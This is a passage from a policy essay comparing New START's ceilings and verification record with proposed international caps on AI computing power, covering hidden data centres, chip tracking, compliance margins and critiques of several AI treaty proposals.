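Chips in a warehouse are more like spare missiles. They are useless until someone installs them in a building with power, cooling and a fast network. New START's limit on empty launchers suggests capping the power supply of a developer's data centres as well as its working chips. The example developer needs about 200 megawatts. If it had 220, it could quickly switch on about 20,000 more chips, however many it had in storage. To use the rest, it would have to expand its power supply and perhaps its buildings, which would take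 time and might be visible to satellites.

Installed chips can also stand idle. Where inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching them off and continuously checking that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator could cut the power to a whole building from one point. They consider this reliable, but it is expensive because the chips bring in no revenue while they are off.

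### Chips sold, retired or moved abroad

Suppose the developer sells 50,000 of its 200,000 chips to a foreign company and rents them back. The developer now owns only 150,000 chips but can do as much computation as before. A ceiling based on ownership would not cover the rented chips, so the rules would also have to count computation that a developer rents.

New START prevented a similar problem by barring both countries from transferring strategic weapons to third parties or basing them abroad. It made an exception for existing arrangements, such as the American supply of Trident missiles to Britain. A complete ban on transfers would be much harder to apply to chips, because companies legally buy and sell them in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that would normally refuse transfers to places beyond its control. For other sales, a regulator could keep a chip in the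 seller's count until the buyer had entered the same serial number in its own ledger, so that no chip dropped out of the total during a sale.

The regulator has to decide what counts as retiring a chip. Disabling it in software would be like disabling a Trident tube, because someone might reverse it. Crushing it would be closer to blowing up a silo. Inspectors who wanted to recheck the Trident tubes knew to look on 14 submarines, but they may never find a disabled chip once it leaves a monitored site. It would be safer to require owners to destroy retired chips or keep them in sealed storage.

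Old chips could still be valuable to someone who could not buy new ones. If 30,000 retired chips each ran at a third of the speed of an H100, together they could do as much computation as 10,000 H100s.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verifying a compute agreement into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible if smaller amounts of computation became dangerous.

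The other two tasks are less sensitive to scale. Inspectors monitor declared chips individually, so they can use the same methods whether a violation needs a thousand chips or a million, although the cost rises as more sites need monitoring. Governments can also track new chips one by one, and could halt production if necessary because so few factories can make them. But smaller hidden data centres are harder to find, because they are harder to recognise and many more buildings could contain them.

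| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

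The evidence that satellites can detect data centres above 10 megawatts comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it. The test was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But their 10-megawatt estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government or company did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

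Sales records and other documents reveal who owns chips more often than where the chips are. Epoch AI could identify the owners of more than three-quarters of the leading AI chips but the locations of only 15 percent. It looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would probably locate more. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not link to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

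A ban on concealment like New START's would help inspectors less with data centres than with missile silos. The chips are always indoors, so satellites can see only the building and its cooling and power equipment. Governments could promise to share electricity records and not to disguise that equipment, but small data centres would still look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and list methods for finding hidden chips. Six of the proposals include satellite surveillance, and the other two include none of the listed methods.

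Factory monitoring could make the search for hidden chips much easier. If governments tracked every new chip into a monitored data centre, they would have to search only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. But companies would already have acquired some 20 million chips before monitoring began, so the first declarations would be very important, because factory monitoring would not catch chips that owners left out of them.

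The rules would also have to define which chips count. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. If developers learned to train dangerous models on these, they could openly acquire a lot of computing power outside the agreement, much as critics feared Russia might deploy missiles on trains outside treaty limits.

If the developer with 200,000 chips hid 5 percent of them, those 10,000 chips would draw about 10 megawatts. A single building holding them all would be close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. But because the agreement would limit the developer's total, ten sites with 1,000 chips each would matter just as much, and they would be far harder to detect.

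At 40 percent of their rated speed, the 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is 13 times the EU's threshold for a single model, so missing them would be a serious failure under a ban on large training runs. Under a yearly ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the error would be only about 5 percent, comparable to missing 35 undeclared missiles alongside a force of 700.

An aggregate ceiling can work despite hidden chips in this way only while it remains high. If governments cut it every year to keep pace with better algorithms, the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in the earlier example would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years. The same 10,000 hidden chips could then do ten times the computation the developer is legally allowed.

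## Judging compliance: the record from 2011 to 2026

New START's ceilings stayed the same for 15 years, but verification by the United States and Russia ended in stages. Inspectors visited bases from 2011 until March 2020. The governments then exchanged data without inspections for almost three years, and from February 2023 they did neither. Comparing American officials' conclusions about Russian compliance in each period gives some idea of how useful the inspections and data were. The comparison is imperfect because relations between the two countries collapsed over the same years and Russia kept promising to respect the ceilings.

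### How verification stopped

According to Liang and Kimball's *New START on the Brink* (2026), both countries met the ceilings by the deadline of 5 February 2018, although Russia disputed the American count of launchers. In March 2020 they agreed to pause inspections because of the coronavirus, so the pause was not a violation. Schneider notes in *Trust Without Verification* (2022) that the State Department still certified in early 2022 that Russia was complying with the treaty. The United States was still receiving Russia's database every six months and notifications of changes in between.

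In August 2022 Russia refused to accept an American inspection. It argued that the two sides no longer had equal access because Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian inspectors and made visas difficult to get, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. The U.S. State Department rejected this explanation. Its *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) states that the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022, and that Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, department officials thought the real cause was Russian anger at the measures other countries had taken over the invasion of Ukraine.

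On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He and the Foreign Ministry argued that American inspectors could gather intelligence to help Ukraine attack Russian bases, as Kirpekar explained in a March 2023 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia promised to stay within the ceilings and to keep announcing its missile test launches. It stopped sending the treaty's other notifications on 28 February and did not provide its next data update. Putin said Russia would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks.

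The United States responded by withholding the same things from Russia. It did not send its data update on 30 March. From 1 June it also withheld notifications and telemetry, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and their aircrews. It still observed the ceilings, and in May it published its three totals, a small part of the data it had withheld.

International law allows a country to use such countermeasures to persuade another to comply again, and the State Department described its own as proportionate and reversible. They did not persuade Russia to comply, and they left it knowing less about American forces without restoring anything the United States had lost.

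### What the State Department concluded each year

When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required a report by 31 January each year on whether Russia was complying. The table shows how the judgements changed.

| Year covered | What the United States was receiving | Certified Russia's compliance? | Judgement on the limit of 1,550 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data, but no inspections | Yes | Included in the certification |
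| 2022 | Data, but no inspections | No | Russia was "likely under" the limit at the end of the year |
| 2023 | Neither after February | No | Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit |
| 2024 | Neither | No | Russia "may have exceeded" it "by a small number" for part of the year |

The State Department refused to certify Russia's compliance for 2022 because Russia had denied access, not because it had too many weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* quotes officials as having "less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations". The officials called this a serious concern but did not count it as noncompliance.

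In a later assessment, the department found no significant Russian activity above the ceilings as of 1 July 2023. It warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia continued to withhold verification, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. The department thought Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023 but could not verify this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*.

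In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the U.S. State Department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's ceilings at any point in 2024. But it also thought that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly. The department did not say publicly how many warheads over the limit would count as a large excess.

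The department called the possible excess a "serious compliance concern", but it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. The United States tolerated a possible small excess, although the treaty allowed none.

The next report was due on 31 January 2026, five days before the treaty expired. No public report on 2025 appears to have followed, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the requirement lapsed with the treaty.

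### Why warheads were harder to follow than launchers

The State Department raised its concern about the warhead limit, not the limits of 700 and 800 on missiles, launchers and bombers. This fits *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), in which the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, predicted that each country would keep counting the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with "fairly high confidence" but become less sure about warheads.

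Suppose a country's last declaration listed 900 warheads, and satellites now show that it has 300 missiles with room for six warheads each. Analysts can't tell from the missile count alone whether the missiles still carry 900 warheads or as many as 1,800, though other intelligence may narrow the range.

Notifications had helped analysts track warheads between declarations. For example, when Russia reported that it had moved a missile into storage or unloaded a submarine's missiles before a long overhaul, analysts could subtract the warheads from the deployed total. Without these reports, analysts had to notice the movement themselves and estimate how many warheads it involved.

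This mattered because Russia's last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. If Russia had returned one missile with three warheads to its silo before removing any elsewhere, it would have been two over. A submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each would have added 64. Routine maintenance could therefore have caused a small excess, although the State Department has not said publicly whether it did.

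Schneider (2023), a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Death of the New START Treaty* that satellites cannot reveal whether Russia has secretly put warheads back on its missiles. This is a good objection to claims about one or a few missiles. It is weaker against the finding that Russia made no large-scale increase, because crews would have had to open many silos and bring in warheads from storage, which other sensors or spies might have noticed. Outsiders can't judge how good the evidence was, because the department put further details of its findings in a classified annex.

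The change from "likely under" to "may have exceeded" suggests that knowledge was getting worse, but it could also mean that Russia had added a few warheads. In September 2022 Russia had given a specific number for each base, which inspectors could in principle have checked. By 2024 it was giving only a general promise to respect the ceilings, with no figures to check.

The State Department acknowledged that even with inspections and full data, it would have been unsure of the exact number of Russian warheads in 2024.

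### A commission with only two members

The treaty's forum for questions like these was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian delegations were supposed to meet at least twice a year. The commission decided how many test launches the two sides would share telemetry from, and each country could use it to demonstrate how it had converted or eliminated weapons. It could also revise technical procedures, as it did in its sixth agreement, which changed the treaty's rules on discussing telemetry.

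The commission could act only if both countries agreed. It had no neutral chair to break a tie. When a country thought the treaty should cover a new weapon, it could raise the question, but the other could refuse. The United States asked about Burevestnik, a cruise missile of intercontinental range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross an ocean. Russia refused to discuss putting them under the limits, which was its right, according to Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*

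The commission last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. Russia called off a meeting planned for November 2022 in Egypt, at first describing this as a postponement, the Arms Control Association reported. In March 2023 the United States asked for an emergency session. Russia refused, saying it had suspended the treaty, so the two sides could not use the commission to discuss the suspension.

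A body like this can settle technical questions between governments that want a treaty to continue, but it can't decide who is right when each accuses the other of a violation, or make either one open its bases. The United States and Russia each judged the other's compliance, and neither accepted the other's verdict.

### The offer to keep the limits for another year

New START allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the ceilings for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the nuclear balance. He did not offer to bring back inspections or data exchanges.

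President Trump first said the proposal to extend New START's central limits sounded like a good idea. By January 2026 he was saying "If it expires, it expires", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). The United States had not formally replied to the proposal when the treaty ended on 5 February. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

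Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement that week (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that any extension would have to be formal (PBS, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Five days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

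Supporters of the offer thought a year's delay would give the United States time to plan its response to China's growing arsenal without also facing new Russian deployments. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States if both countries began to expand their forces. Supporters also argued that the United States could use the year to prepare its own increase.

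Weaver, a former nuclear adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for rejecting the offer. He expected the United States to need a larger force to deter Russia and China at the same time, and thought delaying the increase would make it harder. He wrote that limits without verification would reward Russia for its violation and encourage it to cheat again. The limits would also not cover Burevestnik and Poseidon. If Trump wanted to accept anyway, Weaver thought Russia should first have to restore all the treaty's verification measures and agree to count these weapons toward the limits.

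His point about verification is fair, but rejecting the offer gave the United States no more information about Russian warheads. It would have had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence either way, and the treaty's ban on interfering with those satellites also expired. His argument about China is stronger, because the ceilings would have stopped the United States from deploying more warheads. Over a single year, though, the effect would probably have been modest, because on Knox's timetable only the bombers could have been loaded quickly.

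### Inspections without strict ceilings

Albertson (2026) draws a different lesson in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, which calls for a new American-Russian treaty built around data exchanges, notifications, inspections and regular meetings. He argues that numerical limits are "either wholly unnecessary or can be set safely higher" than before. The treaty's main purpose would be to prevent costly mistakes about what the other side is building, while leaving the United States free to respond to China.

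The two countries would exchange information on their whole arsenals, and inspectors could visit warhead storage sites. The treaty would last five years, with an option for five more. It would let the United States withdraw if China expanded its forces, and let Russia withdraw if the United States expanded its missile defences.

Information about a rival's arsenal is useful even without a limit on its size, because a government that knows its rival has 1,600 warheads doesn't need to plan for 2,600. Albertson also has a practical reason to avoid strict limits, since he expects them to be the hardest part of an agreement to negotiate.

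But Russia has been more willing to accept numerical limits than inspections. In 2023 it kept the limits but stopped verification, and in 2025 it offered to do the same for another year. According to *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, Russia took a similar position in 2020, when it accepted an American proposal for a one-year freeze on all warheads but rejected any verification of it. Under Albertson's treaty, Russia would mainly have to grant the access it had refused, and extend that access to its storage sites. I think this is the main weakness of his proposal, although Russia might reconsider if the war in Ukraine ended.

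### The talks in December 2026

The American government wants an agreement that includes China and covers all Russian nuclear warheads. China refuses to join reduction talks while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. CISAC puts the arsenals at about 600 warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia. An equal limit would either let China expand greatly or make the other two cut deeply, and an unequal limit would require China to accept fewer warheads than the others. CISAC therefore considers another American-Russian treaty more realistic, with separate talks on simpler measures among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

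Six months after New START expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the United States and Russia were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

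Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) thought China had succeeded in avoiding a commitment to three-way nuclear talks.

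As of early December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic forces. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, but that falls far short of a limit on compute.

### Who decides whether a developer is over the limit

A compute agreement would need clearer rules than New START had for small excesses. Suppose the developer with 200,000 chips has a yearly ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and declares 2.48 × 10²⁷. If inspectors can measure the total only to within 5 percent, the true figure could be from about 2.36 to 2.60 × 10²⁷. The developer may be complying, but nobody can certify that it is. Russia was in a similar position after declaring 1,549 warheads.

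The parties could avoid this by requiring the developer to stay far enough below the ceiling to allow for the uncertainty:

highest permitted declaration = ceiling ÷ (1 + margin of error)

With a 5 percent margin, the developer could declare up to 2.38 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it made its work harder to check by restricting the inspectors' access, and the margin rose to 20 percent, it could declare only 2.08 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

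Someone would still have to set the margin. Within one country, a regulator could set it and the developer could appeal to a court. Two rival governments would probably need a neutral technical panel or a formula fixed in advance, because a commission where each has a veto could deadlock.

They would also have to decide what counts as a small excess. A small breach of a warhead limit may be a single warhead, but exceeding the developer's ceiling by 1 percent would add 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the EU's threshold for a single model. That could be enough to train another powerful model.

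### How long a correction may take

A country with too many deployed warheads can return to compliance by removing some. A developer can't undo computation, but the agreement could deduct the excess from the developer's next allowance. The developer would lose less than four days of normal work for a 1 percent excess and about 73 days for a 20 percent excess.

The rules would need a deadline for a developer to offset any excess compute by using less later. Otherwise, a developer could use next year's compute to finish a model now and delay the offsetting cuts until its competitors had fallen behind. The agreement might also bar the developer from using or selling the model until it had offset the excess, because the model would remain valuable even if the chips then stood idle.

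### What happens when inspectors lose access

The United States decided to revoke Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023, almost ten months after Russia refused an inspection in August 2022. That was slow, but expanding a missile force is slow too. In ten months at full speed, however, the developer's chips could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice its yearly ceiling.

If a developer stopped allowing access, the agreement could let the parties count all its chips as running at full speed from the last verified moment. If the developer had its whole yearly allowance left, the count would reach the ceiling after 146 days, or after 73 if it had already used half. If it hadn't restored access by then, the other parties could treat it as over the limit without proving what its chips had done.

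They would also need to agree on how to respond. A regulator could order a company to shut down its chips. A government could stop selling chips to a country that had refused access, or declare itself free to exceed its own ceiling. If it only refused access in return, as the United States did in 2023, each side would know less about the other.

Access might also stop for reasons unrelated to compute. Russia linked inspections to the war in Ukraine, and China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some cooperation can survive such a dispute if it is covered by a separate agreement. The United States and Russia still notify each other of their missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Governments could similarly require reports of chip shipments under a separate agreement, so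 that a country that suspended inspections would still have to send them.

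## Where the comparison with compute holds and where it fails

Baker, Scher and the AI Futures Project have all used ideas from arms control to suggest limits on AI, but none of them proposes the treaties' main device, a cap on each side's total. Many of their critics aren't objecting to a total cap either. For example, an objection to inspecting what AI chips do may have little force against a rule about how many chips each side has.

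### Baker's "qualified optimism"

In 2023 Baker described his view of AI treaties as "qualified optimism". He had studied three groups of nuclear agreements: those to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, those to limit American and Soviet forces, and those to ban tests. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failures, and it caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Some weaker, earlier systems failed. International inspectors who focused on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite their inspections.

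A record of no known failures is encouraging, but undetected cheating would leave the same record. Iraq is the more worrying precedent for a ceiling on compute, because a total is wrong if it leaves out a secret site, however carefully inspectors check the declared ones.

Baker's optimism depends on two kinds of preparation. Engineers have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers they can extend quickly in a crisis. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

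Engineers have made some progress on verification. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. It is a working paper, written partly to find out where other researchers disagree.

The time available to build a verification regime may be short. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

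### A draft agreement that limits runs and clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites START as a precedent, but it doesn't cap each country's total compute. It limits single training runs and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take almost 2,500 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was the largest known training run when Epoch AI compiled its figures.

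Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every intellectual task, rather than balance two countries' computing power. A country could therefore have a very large number of chips in monitored data centres, as long as the chips only ran existing models or did other permitted work. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, and would at first need continuous physical access to them. The proposal is more like START II's ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs than a limit on all warheads.

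The draft is also stricter than a freeze, because its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a quarter of the compute already used to train DeepSeek-R1. The parties could change the limit later, and might need to as algorithms improved.

### Plan A lets the number of chips grow

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the governments would first track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, then move them to licensed data centres. Each side could send auditors to inspect the other's data centres.

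After that, both countries would keep adding chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends this choice. AI can progress through more chips or better algorithms. Algorithms can leak to secret projects, but governments can physically guard chips. More chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more computation.

The same author estimates that a well-run Plan A would have a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50 percent for ten years of "harsh compute caps" with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are personal guesses, but the reasoning behind them is a serious objection to a simple total limit. A cap on all computation restricts safety research as much as any other work, unless the parties exempt it and find a way to police the exemption.

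The growing stock of chips is also dangerous because, if the agreement collapsed, both countries could race ahead much faster than before. Plan A calls the extra chips "dry tinder" and puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent.

Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its chips there, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflected the balance before the deal. This reserve is the part of Plan A most like a treaty ceiling, since it gives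 each side an agreed amount, but it would matter only if the deal failed.

A total ceiling would stop the extra chips from accumulating. Forethought argues that the value of this depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. A faster race could make things much worse if the chance of catastrophe were otherwise 10 percent, but hardly any worse if it were already 99 percent.

One contributor to Plan A prefers to restrict chips instead of algorithms. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, they suggest that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. They give no calculation for that figure.

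### Is "count-and-cap" a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and skilled people, not a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Dodge and Hochberg write that countries compete over GPU-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in a conversation with one of them.

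They are right about engineers and largely right about model weights, which are easy to copy. But a limit on chips also limits GPU-hours, since 10,000 chips can provide at most 87.6 million in a year. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start counting chips immediately if they let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify.

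The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is a good argument against trying to limit particular uses by looking at hardware. It doesn't apply to a total ceiling, because both jobs count equally toward it.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and even the use of chips already in circulation. They admit that enforcement is poor. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over the alleged diversion of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If chips are hard to track without the other country's cooperation, that is a reason to want inspectors in its data centres.

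Their argument about cheating is harder to answer. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, but expect the Chinese government to let its companies ignore it. They also note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing effective about it. Baker's record suggests that strong verification systems catch serious violations, but it can't show that governments will act on what they learn. A compute ceiling would need a credible response to violations, such as an agreed right for the other side to exceed its own limit.

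### When better monitoring reveals more secrets

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts that monitoring compute is promising but warns that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China having to declare every training run above a certain size. The records needed to check these declarations could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, or which data centres do military work. A government that feared such leaks would share less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

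Technical experts can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to help distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

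Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should receive evidence of compliance through a system that separates it from other secrets, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

A total ceiling can avoid much of the problem if it counts every chip at full capacity. Inspectors then need to know how many chips of each type a country has, but not what the chips did, so the country reveals its total computing power but not the timing of its experiments. But it has to leave part of its allowance unused. If the parties count measured use instead, or add a sub-limit on training, inspectors need workload records again and Daley's warning applies in full.

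### Would rivals keep the bargain?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that large data centres are relatively easy to observe but doubts that this makes Plan A workable. China might like a deal that gave it American algorithms and time to catch up, but the United States would probably reject it. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Friedman argues that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but gives neither country a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. The countries would also have to trust each other's first declarations, because inspectors would start from them.

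New START's history supports him. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges because of its conflict with the West over Ukraine, not because inspectors could no longer count warheads. But an agreement can be worth having even if it doesn't last. Under New START, hostile governments kept to the ceilings for years and learned a lot about each other's forces.

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. SALT I was quite close to this, with a five-year term and no inspectors. A short agreement to cap the number of chips in large data centres would fit his approach better than Plan A does.

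*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for a different gap. The plan explains how governments would see each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to prohibit. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping settle a dispute about a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling. Mutual destruction of chips also needs a clear trigger, but experts might disagree about whether an AI system was becoming dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

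One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one. A numerical ceiling would supply some of the missing structure because the parties would agree in advance on a maximum number of chips, but they would still have to argue about whether a particular training method was safe.

### Thousands of weapons and millions of chips

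New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers. By January 2026 the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 8,700 chips a day, more than five times the number of warheads that New START let each side deploy.

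The large number of chips makes a ceiling more expensive but still workable. Software can keep the records, and inspectors can check them with samples that barely grow as the number of chips rises. Many chips are also housed together. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, for example, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

Missing a small percentage is a bigger problem with compute than with strategic arms. If Plan A's governments found 98.5 percent of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 225,000. At 40 percent of their rated speed, those could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than five times the computation used to train Grok 4.

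The required accuracy also rises with the stock. To rule out a secret project with 150,000 H100-equivalents, governments have to account for 99 percent of a stock of 15 million. If the stock grows to 150 million, they have to account for 99.9 percent. A ceiling that stopped the growth would keep the required accuracy from rising further.

### A stock that more than doubles in a year

Arsenals changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. Around 1969, the Soviet Union had about 1,050 ICBM launchers and was adding some 200 a year, a growth rate of roughly 19 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023 but still far faster than the Soviet build-up.

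If each year's additions are 2.5 times the previous year's, the latest year accounts for 60 percent of all capacity ever added, and the latest two years for 84 percent. On that assumption, about 9 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, and another 22.5 million would arrive in 2026, bringing the total to about 37.5 million. If governments proposed a freeze at 15 million in January 2026 and signed it that December, they would have to switch off about 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

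An individual company's compute can grow even faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A cap at the 2023 level would have allowed OpenAI only 6 percent of its 2025 capacity.

The parties can keep a ceiling despite growth on this scale, but they need a different rule for setting it. They could define the ceiling as whatever each side had on a given date, since a negotiated number would be out of date before they signed. They could also let it rise on a schedule, perhaps by 20 percent a year. Either way, the longer they wait, the more chips there will be to find or give up.

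Fast growth in chip production makes it easier to account for the chips that exist. If inspectors started recording every new chip at the factory, and production kept growing at the recent rate, after two years their records would cover 84 percent of all the computing capacity ever made. But a strict ceiling would end that growth. Most of the permitted chips would then date from before monitoring began, and inspectors would depend much more on the first declarations.

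### More capability from each FLOP

A warhead's explosive power stays much the same throughout its life. More accurate missiles made warheads more dangerous to silos, so even a fixed number of weapons could become more threatening. But algorithms improve much faster than missile guidance did. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall, so the figures overstate the gain from algorithms.

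A ceiling meant to stop AI from becoming more capable will fail if it never changes, because algorithms will improve. Lowering the ceiling on a fixed schedule helps only if the schedule matches the actual rate of algorithmic improvement. The table shows how much useful work a country could get from its allowance after four years, with the starting amount set to 1.

| Actual yearly improvement in algorithms | Ceiling never changes | Ceiling falls to a third each year |
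|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 81 | 1 |
| 5-fold | 625 | 7.7 |
| 9-fold | 6,561 | 81 |

If negotiators assumed a threefold improvement and the real rate was twofold, they would needlessly cut useful computing by 80 percent. If the real rate was ninefold, the ceiling would fail as badly as a fixed ceiling would under a threefold improvement.

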